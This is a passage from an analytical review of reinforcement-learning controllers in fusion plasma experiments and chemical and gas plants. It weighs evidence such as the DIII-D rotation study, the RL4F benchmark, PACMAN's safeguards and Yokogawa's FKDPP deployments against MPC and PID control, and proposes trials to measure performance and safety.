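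The training data came from about 18,000 DIII-D shots spanning more than a decade. At roughly four seconds each, that is about 20 hours of plasma. The simulator was an ensemble of 25 networks trained on these records. Each simulated run used one network, picked at random, so the policy had to work in all of them. Every 20 milliseconds, the policy adjusted the power and torque of the particle beams, the gas flow and the microwave heating.

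Before testing on the machine, the team compared 13 ways of learning a policy by replaying three past shots in the ensemble. The table shows some of the results, where a lower score means rotation stayed closer to its target.

| Method | Error in simulation |
|---|---|
| PPO, trained inside the ensemble | 29.50 |
| Imitation of past commands | 36.48 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 54.52 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 80.79 |
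| MOPO, which penalises uncertain predictions | 84.63 |

Imitation beat nine of the twelve reinforcement-learning methods. Sonker and colleagues conclude that penalties for straying from the data made the learners too cautious. PPO had an advantage because it was trained on the same networks that scored it, whereas the two Q-learning methods learned directly from the records. But MOPO also had access to those networks and ranked near the bottom. The scores measure only tracking, so an operator cannot use them to judge whether the cautious policies would have been safer.

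The team then ran the PPO policy on DIII-D and published one shot in detail. When the target rotation dropped, the policy slightly reduced the twisting force and sharply increased the gas, and the plasma slowed. The same policy tracked its targets well in simulation, but in this shot the rotation stayed a consistent distance from them, and at one point it jumped near the core for reasons nobody could identify.

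Much of the gap probably came from the measurements rather than from the plasma's physics. The training data used smooth profiles that software reconstructs after a shot. During a shot, the policy received faster but noisier estimates from another program. A model trained on these estimates learned poorly, so the team instead added random noise to the policy's inputs, which does not correct a consistent difference between the two kinds of measurement. The model also left out delays in the equipment. DIII-D had gone through several upgrades while the records accumulated, so old shots came from a somewhat different machine. Some of the heating equipment also malfunctioned on the day of the experiment.

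### A benchmark without a machine

Machine time is scarce, so researchers want to rank methods without it. Bao, Sonker and colleagues released a benchmark for this purpose, RL4F, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026). Its four tasks are to control how rotation, density, temperature and pressure vary from the plasma's core to its edge. The data cover 5,882 shots and nearly 950,000 time steps.

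All of these time steps are predictions from an ensemble of 25 networks. The team trained the ensemble on real DIII-D shots, then fed it the commands from those shots. Each method learns from these predictions and is then scored in the same ensemble. The plasma therefore follows exactly the same dynamics in the data and the test, which never happens on a real machine. RL4F can show which method learns best from a fixed dataset, but it cannot measure the sim-to-real gap.

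The methods rank differently in RL4F than in the rotation study by Sonker and colleagues. Imitation did clearly worse than the offline reinforcement-learning methods on all four RL4F tasks, but it beat most of them in the rotation study, which used real records for training. RAMBO, the best method for rotation in RL4F, came fifth in the earlier study. The two tests used different shots and targets, so the switch to generated data may not be the only cause. Still, a team that relied on the benchmark alone might well pick the wrong method for the machine.

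RL4F also leaves safety out of its reward, which measures only tracking error, so a policy is not penalized for steering close to an instability if the profile stays on target. The team used data only from the steady middle part of each shot and removed outliers, so the dataset probably contains few examples of a plasma becoming unstable. A version with recorded disruptions and a separate constraint on approaching them would be more useful for research on constrained learning.

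### PACMAN and the danger of doing nothing

DIII-D runs many of its learned controllers inside a common framework called PACMAN. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe how it protects the machine from bad data and bad commands. It repeats four stages, typically every 5 to 50 milliseconds:

1. Collect the measurements and check them. A temperature below zero, a reading that is too old or a shape calculation that failed to converge counts as a fault.
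2. Run the learned models. A model normally does not run if an input it needs is faulty.
3. Let each controller turn the results into requests, for example for more heating power. If any of its inputs has a fault, a controller requests nothing.
4. Compare the requests. If two controllers make conflicting requests of the same equipment, send neither and alert the operators. Otherwise, cut each request to fixed minimum and maximum values and pass it on.

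The lower-level programs that operate the beams and gas valves also have their own limits. These are simple checks on inputs and outputs, not a safety filter, because PACMAN does not predict what a command will do to the plasma. A heating request within the limits goes through even if the plasma is about to become unstable.

The framework also lets engineers give a learned model less control. In one experiment, a network only estimated the chance of a tearing instability, and a hand-written rule acted on the estimate. When the estimate passed 10%, the rule aimed one microwave source at the place where the instability would form, and at 20% it aimed a second source there. The rule used a smoothed estimate, so a single bad reading could not redirect the sources. Another experiment gave a reinforcement-learning policy full control of the heating, subject only to the fixed limits.

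PACMAN responds to both faults and conflicts by sending no command, but Rothstein and colleagues admit that inaction can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action. In one shot on HL-3, for example, Wu and colleagues deliberately held the coil voltages constant for 30 milliseconds after 100 milliseconds of learned control, and the plasma's current and shape began to oscillate. The very unstable TCV plasma would have hit the wall much sooner.

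PACMAN avoids the worst of this because it does not have to keep the plasma in place from one millisecond to the next. Its designers consider it unsuitable for vertical instabilities, which can grow out of control in less than a millisecond. Faster controllers handle those and keep working when PACMAN sends no commands. A missed command or two may not matter for slow equipment. But if the temperature measurement fails just as the plasma approaches a tearing instability, PACMAN could withhold the command that would have reduced the heating.

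For each kind of fault, engineers have to decide in advance whether to hold the last setting, hand over to a fallback controller or end the shot. Rothstein and colleagues suggest that future versions could respond to faults by ramping the plasma down safely. That would be an improvement, but a ramp-down is itself a control task that takes time, needs working sensors and can end in a disruption. It would be too slow for anything that develops in under a millisecond.

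### From short pulses to a power plant

The disagreement over whether to train controllers on physics or on records arises partly because the experiments involved different tasks. Sonker and colleagues point out that physicists understand the dynamics of a plasma's shape fairly well, and that controllers trained on physics have succeeded mainly at controlling shape. No comparably accurate simulator exists for the rotation profile, so records were the natural choice. On HL-3, training on records worked for shape too. But none of these experiments compared a controller trained on physics with one trained on records for the same task on the same machine.

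There are no records for a new tokamak or an untried plasma shape, so the first learned controller for either would have to come from a physics simulator. On HL-3, a handful of new shots was enough to correct a learned model after a moderate increase in current. A sensible approach is therefore to start with physics and correct it with records once the machine is running. Simulator training seems good enough to produce a controller that works on its first day, but the error measured in simulation does not seem to be a reliable guide to the error on the real machine.

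The experiments cover very short periods. On HL-3, the learned policy was in control for a total of about one second across six shots, whereas Loon's balloons flew under learned control for thousands of hours. Such short tests give sensors little time to drift and coils little time to heat up. Researchers on present machines can also discard a failed shot and try again. The disruption on TCV ended an experiment and gave the team useful information, but a disruption in a power plant could lead to repairs and months without income.

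Subbotin and colleagues argue that power plants will be easier in one respect, because they will run in only a few conditions. Engineers could train a policy for that narrow range and treat everything outside it as a failure that triggers machine protection. This would suit a frozen policy, whose training range is known. But shutting down a large plasma quickly is risky, so the protection must not trigger often. Power plants will also have fewer sensors and coils near the plasma because of the shielding. The TCV policy used 92 readings, and nobody has shown how well such a policy would work with far fewer.

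### Testing the models against each other

DIII-D would be a good place for a direct comparison, since it has a physics simulator, thousands of recorded shots and a framework for running learned controllers. Researchers could train one policy on physics, one on records and one on a physics simulator corrected with records, then compare all three with a well-tuned conventional controller on the same shape-control task. Each team would publish its policy's predicted error before the experiment, and the operators would run the controllers in random order with the same limits and fallback controller.

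Each controller would need about 13 shots, assuming its shape error varies between shots with a standard deviation of 0.15 cm. The test would then have an 80% chance of confirming, at 95% confidence, a difference as large as the one on TCV, where the controller that looked better in simulation did worse by 0.17 cm. Some shots should go outside the training range, for example by using a current 10% higher than in any training run. If the controllers ranked the same in simulation and on the machine, and the predicted errors were about right, designers could rely on simulation to choose between controllers. Otherwise, they would have to keep testing on hardware.

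The disruption rate would take longer to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one shot in 100 disrupts takes about 300 consecutive shots without a disruption. The DIII-D records used in the rotation study contain fewer than 1,800 shots a year, so this would take about two months of all the machine's shots. Teams could collect the data with less dedicated machine time by taking over for the last second of other people's shots, as Subbotin and colleagues did. One disruption in 100 shots might still be far too many for a reactor. The rest of the reduction would have to come from independent protection that can detect a failing controller and bring the plasma down in time.

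## Is reinforcement learning worth the added risk over conventional control? Chemical and gas plants

Chemical plants have used PID control and MPC for decades, so a learned controller has to perform noticeably better than these methods to justify any extra risk. Sceptics point out that in MPC each pressure or temperature limit is an explicit condition that engineers can read and analyse. Bloor and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself ensure that the plant stays stable or that a measurement settles exactly on its target, both of which process engineers regard as critical.

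Advocates of reinforcement learning reply that MPC depends on an accurate model. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, observe that model errors can seriously degrade MPC, while a model detailed enough to avoid them may be too complex to optimise in real time. Random disturbances add to the computation. If a disturbance can take three values at each of the next ten steps, a planner that allows for every possibility must consider 59,049 futures. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) argues that a learner can do most of this computation in advance, and that the finished policy then needs very little.

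Advocates also point to equipment that operators still run by hand because neither PID control nor MPC could automate it. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has put learned controllers on such equipment in working plants.

### How FKDPP works

Yokogawa's algorithm is Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which it developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Dynamic policy programming limits how far each update can change the policy. In its standard form, the new probability of an action is proportional to

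old probability × exp(ηQ),

where Q is the action's estimated return and η sets the size of the change. Suppose two valve movements are equally likely and one has an estimated return 1 higher than the other. With η at 1, their new probabilities are 73% and 27%, so one misleading batch of data cannot completely reverse the policy.

The kernel measures how similar states are. It lets the algorithm estimate the value of a state from similar ones it has already visited, which reduces the data it needs. "Factorial" refers to splitting a decision about many valves into smaller decisions. Ten valves with five possible movements each have almost 9.8 million combinations but only 50 individual movements.

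*Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) tested an earlier version without the factorial part. Water ran through three tanks in turn, and the controller adjusted a valve above the top tank every two seconds to hold the bottom tank 30% full. The learner trained on the real tanks for 30 trials of 200 steps, which took about four hours. The team repeated the experiment ten times for each version of the learner.

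| Controller | Time to settle within the ±5% band | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| PID control | 208 s | 29.96% |
| Learned, one set of readings per step | Did not settle | 26.56% |
| Learned, four sets of readings per step | 82 s | 31.36% |

The better learner settled in less than half the time but held the water 1.4 percentage points too high. PID control's accumulated-error term removes such offsets. The comparison also somewhat favors the learner, because the team tuned the PID controller with the Ziegler–Nichols method, which often causes overshoot. The other learner failed even though it used the same algorithm, probably because a single set of readings does not show how fast the levels are changing.

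Takami and his colleagues could let the learner make mistakes because the tanks held only water and the team emptied the bottom one before every trial. Operators of a chemical plant cannot experiment this way. The learner also made 6,000 valve decisions over the 30 trials, which would take six weeks at one decision every ten minutes.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, tested a close relative of FKDPP on a larger process, using a commercial simulator of a plant that makes an ingredient of glues and paints. The algorithm learned a stable policy and performed comparably to a state-of-the-art model-based controller. It had no access to the simulator's equations but still needed the simulator for training. Reinforcement learning and MPC therefore both require someone to build a model, and MPC also needs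 one that a computer can optimise quickly.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

In August 2020, Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR began a project at JSR's plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, with a government subsidy for industrial safety. A distillation column there separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column must stay near a set level to protect product quality. The column should also use as much waste heat as possible to reduce steam use. Rain or snow can upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

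Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the plant had tried to automate two key valves with its ordinary control system and with advanced process control, usually a form of MPC. Neither method worked, so operators set the valves by hand. A Yokogawa consultant interviewed in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) recalled that the operators had to make an adjustment every 10 to 15 minutes.

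The companies introduced the learned controller in three stages:

1. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data, and FKDPP learned a policy in it.
2. They checked the policy against past records, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then against live data. Experienced operators reviewed its proposed valve settings and entered them by hand.
3. The policy took direct control of the valves through the plant's existing control system. The interlocks stayed in place, and staff had a plan for a malfunction of the AI.

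According to Yokogawa (2022), the policy then ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The products met their specifications, and operators generally only had to monitor the process. But they were nervous, and several phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023 the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reports that no problems occurred in almost a year of testing, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. The controller was still in use in late 2025.

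This is a much longer test than any of the fusion experiments, but it covers only two valves on one column. If "no problems" means no loss of control, a year without one shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about three a year. The earlier layer-of-protection example assumed one control failure every ten years. Demonstrating that rate on a single column at the same confidence would take about 30 years without a failure.

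Yokogawa's accounts also differ on how well the policy coped with changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement says that the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. The later account says that a new, more stable version went into service in April 2022, after the shutdown. If the later account is right, the test is weaker evidence that a policy can handle plant modifications without being updated.

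Staff told Yokogawa that they were not worried about safety, because the plant has separate safety equipment and they can switch the AI off and return to normal operation. For these two valves, however, normal operation meant manual control, so the fallback is a person who gets less practice the longer the AI runs. The plant could reduce this problem by scheduling regular periods of manual operation, though this would use some extra steam.

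### Forty per cent less steam than manual control

Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials report that the learned controller cut steam use by 40%. The consultant told Chemical Processing that ENEOS Materials had calculated and approved the saving itself. The figure still comes from the vendor and the operator, and the saving is relative to manual control.

Busy operators who can adjust two valves only every 10 or 15 minutes have good reason to use extra steam as a safety margin. Any controller that could adjust both valves continuously might save much of that steam. The 40% saving therefore shows the benefit of automating this column, but not how much of that benefit required reinforcement learning.

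The plant's failed attempts at automation strengthen the case for reinforcement learning, but Yokogawa gives no details of what the engineers tried. Many industrial MPC systems use linear models, which approximate a plant well only near one operating point. The project produced a simulator accurate enough to train a working policy, so engineers could perhaps have used it to build a nonlinear MPC, though the companies do not report trying this.

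The controller keeps the column's level within 5% of its target, and staff would like to reduce that to about 2%.

### The Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several FKDPP controllers work together in the unit that removes acid gases such as hydrogen sulphide. In such a unit, a liquid containing amines absorbs the acid gases, and steam then heats the liquid to drive them out so that the plant can reuse it.

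Yokogawa again trained the controllers in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases, one part of the unit at a time, until they controlled the core process. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the engineers tested the controllers' responses to many disturbances in the simulator and left the plant's interlocks intact.

Yokogawa reported initial results in which amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15%, electricity use fell by about 5%, operation became steadier, and manual intervention dropped sharply. The announcement, which includes a statement from an Aramco executive, says a detailed evaluation was still under way. It does not specify how the plant controlled the unit before, how long the comparison lasted, or how often operators intervened.

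The missing details matter because a controller can save amine and steam in two ways. Operators normally circulate more amine than they need, so that a sudden increase in acid gas does not push the product over its limit. A controller that responds faster can safely reduce this margin, but one that reduces it without responding faster will produce more gas that fails its specification. Publishing the number of hours out of specification before and after the change would show which happened at Fadhili.

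Using several controllers creates a further risk. If one reduces the flow of amine and another reduces the steam that cleans it, each change may be safe alone, but together they may leave too much acid gas in the product. Yokogawa describes the controllers as coordinated but does not explain how. The interlocks should stop a dangerous combination, but they are not designed to prevent months of slightly poor operation.

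### Comparisons with MPC and PID control

The fairest way to judge a learned controller is to run it against a good conventional one on the same task. Yokogawa (2023) reports that in a furnace test, FKDPP cut the settling time by about 65% relative to an automatically tuned PID controller, though a skilled engineer might have tuned the PID controller better. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), one of the algorithm's inventors claims similar improvements in other experiments.

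Model predictive control (MPC) is harder to beat. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated process-control problems, compares three standard learning algorithms with a nonlinear MPC that is given a perfect model and every future disturbance. In one task, the controller adjusts the cooling-water temperature of a reactor to keep a concentration at a target that changes twice in each 25-minute run. All three algorithms followed the changes, though one settled slightly off target for two of the three concentrations. The best came close to the MPC, but the MPC earned the highest reward and varied least between runs.

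No real MPC has a perfect model, so this result is an upper limit on what MPC could achieve. The learned controllers also had an advantage, because they were trained and tested in the same simulator. Their 50,000 training steps correspond to two weeks of continuous operation, during which a real reactor would have made a lot of unusable product.

The ranking can change when the model is wrong, as it did in the biological batch process described earlier. In that case, though, the learned policy kept learning on the process itself. Conventional controllers can fail too, as the fallback controllers did in the simulated tests by Jang and colleagues.

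These comparisons give a plant with a well-tuned MPC little reason to replace it. The case for reinforcement learning is stronger where the available model is poor or too slow to optimise, and strongest where the alternative is an overworked operator.

### Giving the learner a smaller job

A plant can also keep its conventional controllers and let the learner adjust them. Brandner and Lucia apply this idea to batch processes, which operators usually run from a recipe. A simple recipe for filling and emptying a tank has five steps:

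1. Start the feed pump at rate Θ₁.
2. Wait until the level reaches Θ₂.
3. Stop the pump and wait for a time Θ₃.
4. Open the outlet valve to Θ₄ per cent.
5. Wait until the level falls below Θ₅.

The order of the steps is fixed, but the learner chooses the values of Θ and the PID controller settings, and can adapt them to the state of the plant during the batch. A policy that controlled the valves directly every 30 seconds would make 480 decisions in a four-hour batch, whereas this recipe needs five. Brandner and Lucia argue that fewer decisions make it easier to train the policy and keep it within hard limits. Operators can also read each value before the plant uses it.

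In simulations of an industrial polymerisation reactor, the optimised recipe performed nearly as well as optimal control. But this arrangement does not guarantee that the plant will stay within its limits, because PID controllers handle limits only indirectly, through their tuning. Bloor and colleagues describe a stricter approach, in which a learned policy sets an economical schedule and an MPC below it enforces the limits.

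*Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026) tested a similar combination on a simulated industrial process. A learner searched for good operating settings, and a PID controller applied them. Gu, who works for Liveline Technologies, reports that the combination matched the best learner's performance and was as reliable as PID control.

A learner can also be restricted to tuning the PID controller's weights. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) calls this the least invasive of the four arrangements it reviews. But the study it cites as the clearest example leaves a comparison with gain scheduling to future work. In gain scheduling, the controller looks up its weights in a table engineers prepared for different operating conditions. If such a table worked just as well, the plant would not need a learner.

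### Evonik's advisory models

The German chemical company Evonik has reported savings from a system that only advises operators. In November 2026, Chemical Processing reported that Evonik's Oxeno business had introduced AI-based models at its plants in Marl and Antwerp. The models combine machine learning with equations for the physics and chemistry of the process, and draw on more than a million precomputed simulations. Within seconds, they recommend operating conditions that should use less energy while keeping the product within specification. Operators review the recommendations before changing anything.

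Average daily steam use at a column that separates 1-butene fell by 6% after Evonik introduced a dashboard based on these models in late 2024. Evonik's own researchers published this figure. It compares steam use before and after the change, so differences in the feed, the weather or production volume could account for part of the drop.

The 6% at Evonik and the 40% at Yokkaichi come from different columns with different starting points, so the difference between them does not measure the value of direct control. The Evonik result suggests that a plant can get some of the benefit of better operating settings without letting software control its valves. The plant may not need reinforcement learning either, since Evonik's system relies on simulations of different operating conditions.

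Having the AI only advise operators is less practical for the valves at Yokkaichi, which needed 96 to 144 adjustments a day. In the project's second stage, however, operators entered the AI's proposed settings by hand. Comparing the steam savings from that stage with those under direct control could have shown how much direct control added, but Yokogawa's accounts do not give a separate figure for the second stage.

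Evonik is developing a way to send the models' results to its control systems automatically. If it measures steam use and operator interventions before and after that change, it could provide the missing comparison.

### Counting trips, overrides and near misses

A more conclusive trial would compare three ways of running one column that operators now control by hand. The first two could be a nonlinear MPC and a learned policy, built from the same simulator with equal tuning time. In the third, operators would see the learned policy's proposals and decide whether to apply them. The plant would switch between the three every week in random order, with the same interlocks and limits throughout.

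Suppose steam use per tonne of product varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 5%. Running each controller for about 16 weeks would then give an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference between any two of them, at 95% confidence. The trial would take just under a year.

Safety would take longer to compare. If the column trips twice a year under MPC, it would take about 12 years under each controller to have the same chance of detecting that the learned policy doubles the rate. The trial should therefore also count more frequent warning signs:

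- alarms and activations of interlocks
- near misses, such as a level that comes within 1% of its trip point
- occasions when an operator overrides the controller or asks to
- hours in which the product fails its specification

If near misses happen once a week under MPC, running each controller for 24 weeks would be enough to detect a doubling in their rate. Near misses predict trips imperfectly, particularly if the learned policy fails in new ways, so engineers would need to investigate what caused the near misses as well as count them.

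The companies would also have to agree before the trial to publish all the results. Vendors have little incentive to publish a high number of overrides. But the Japanese government helped pay for the Yokkaichi test through a programme meant to improve industrial safety, and a similar grant could require the companies to publish the full alarm and override logs.
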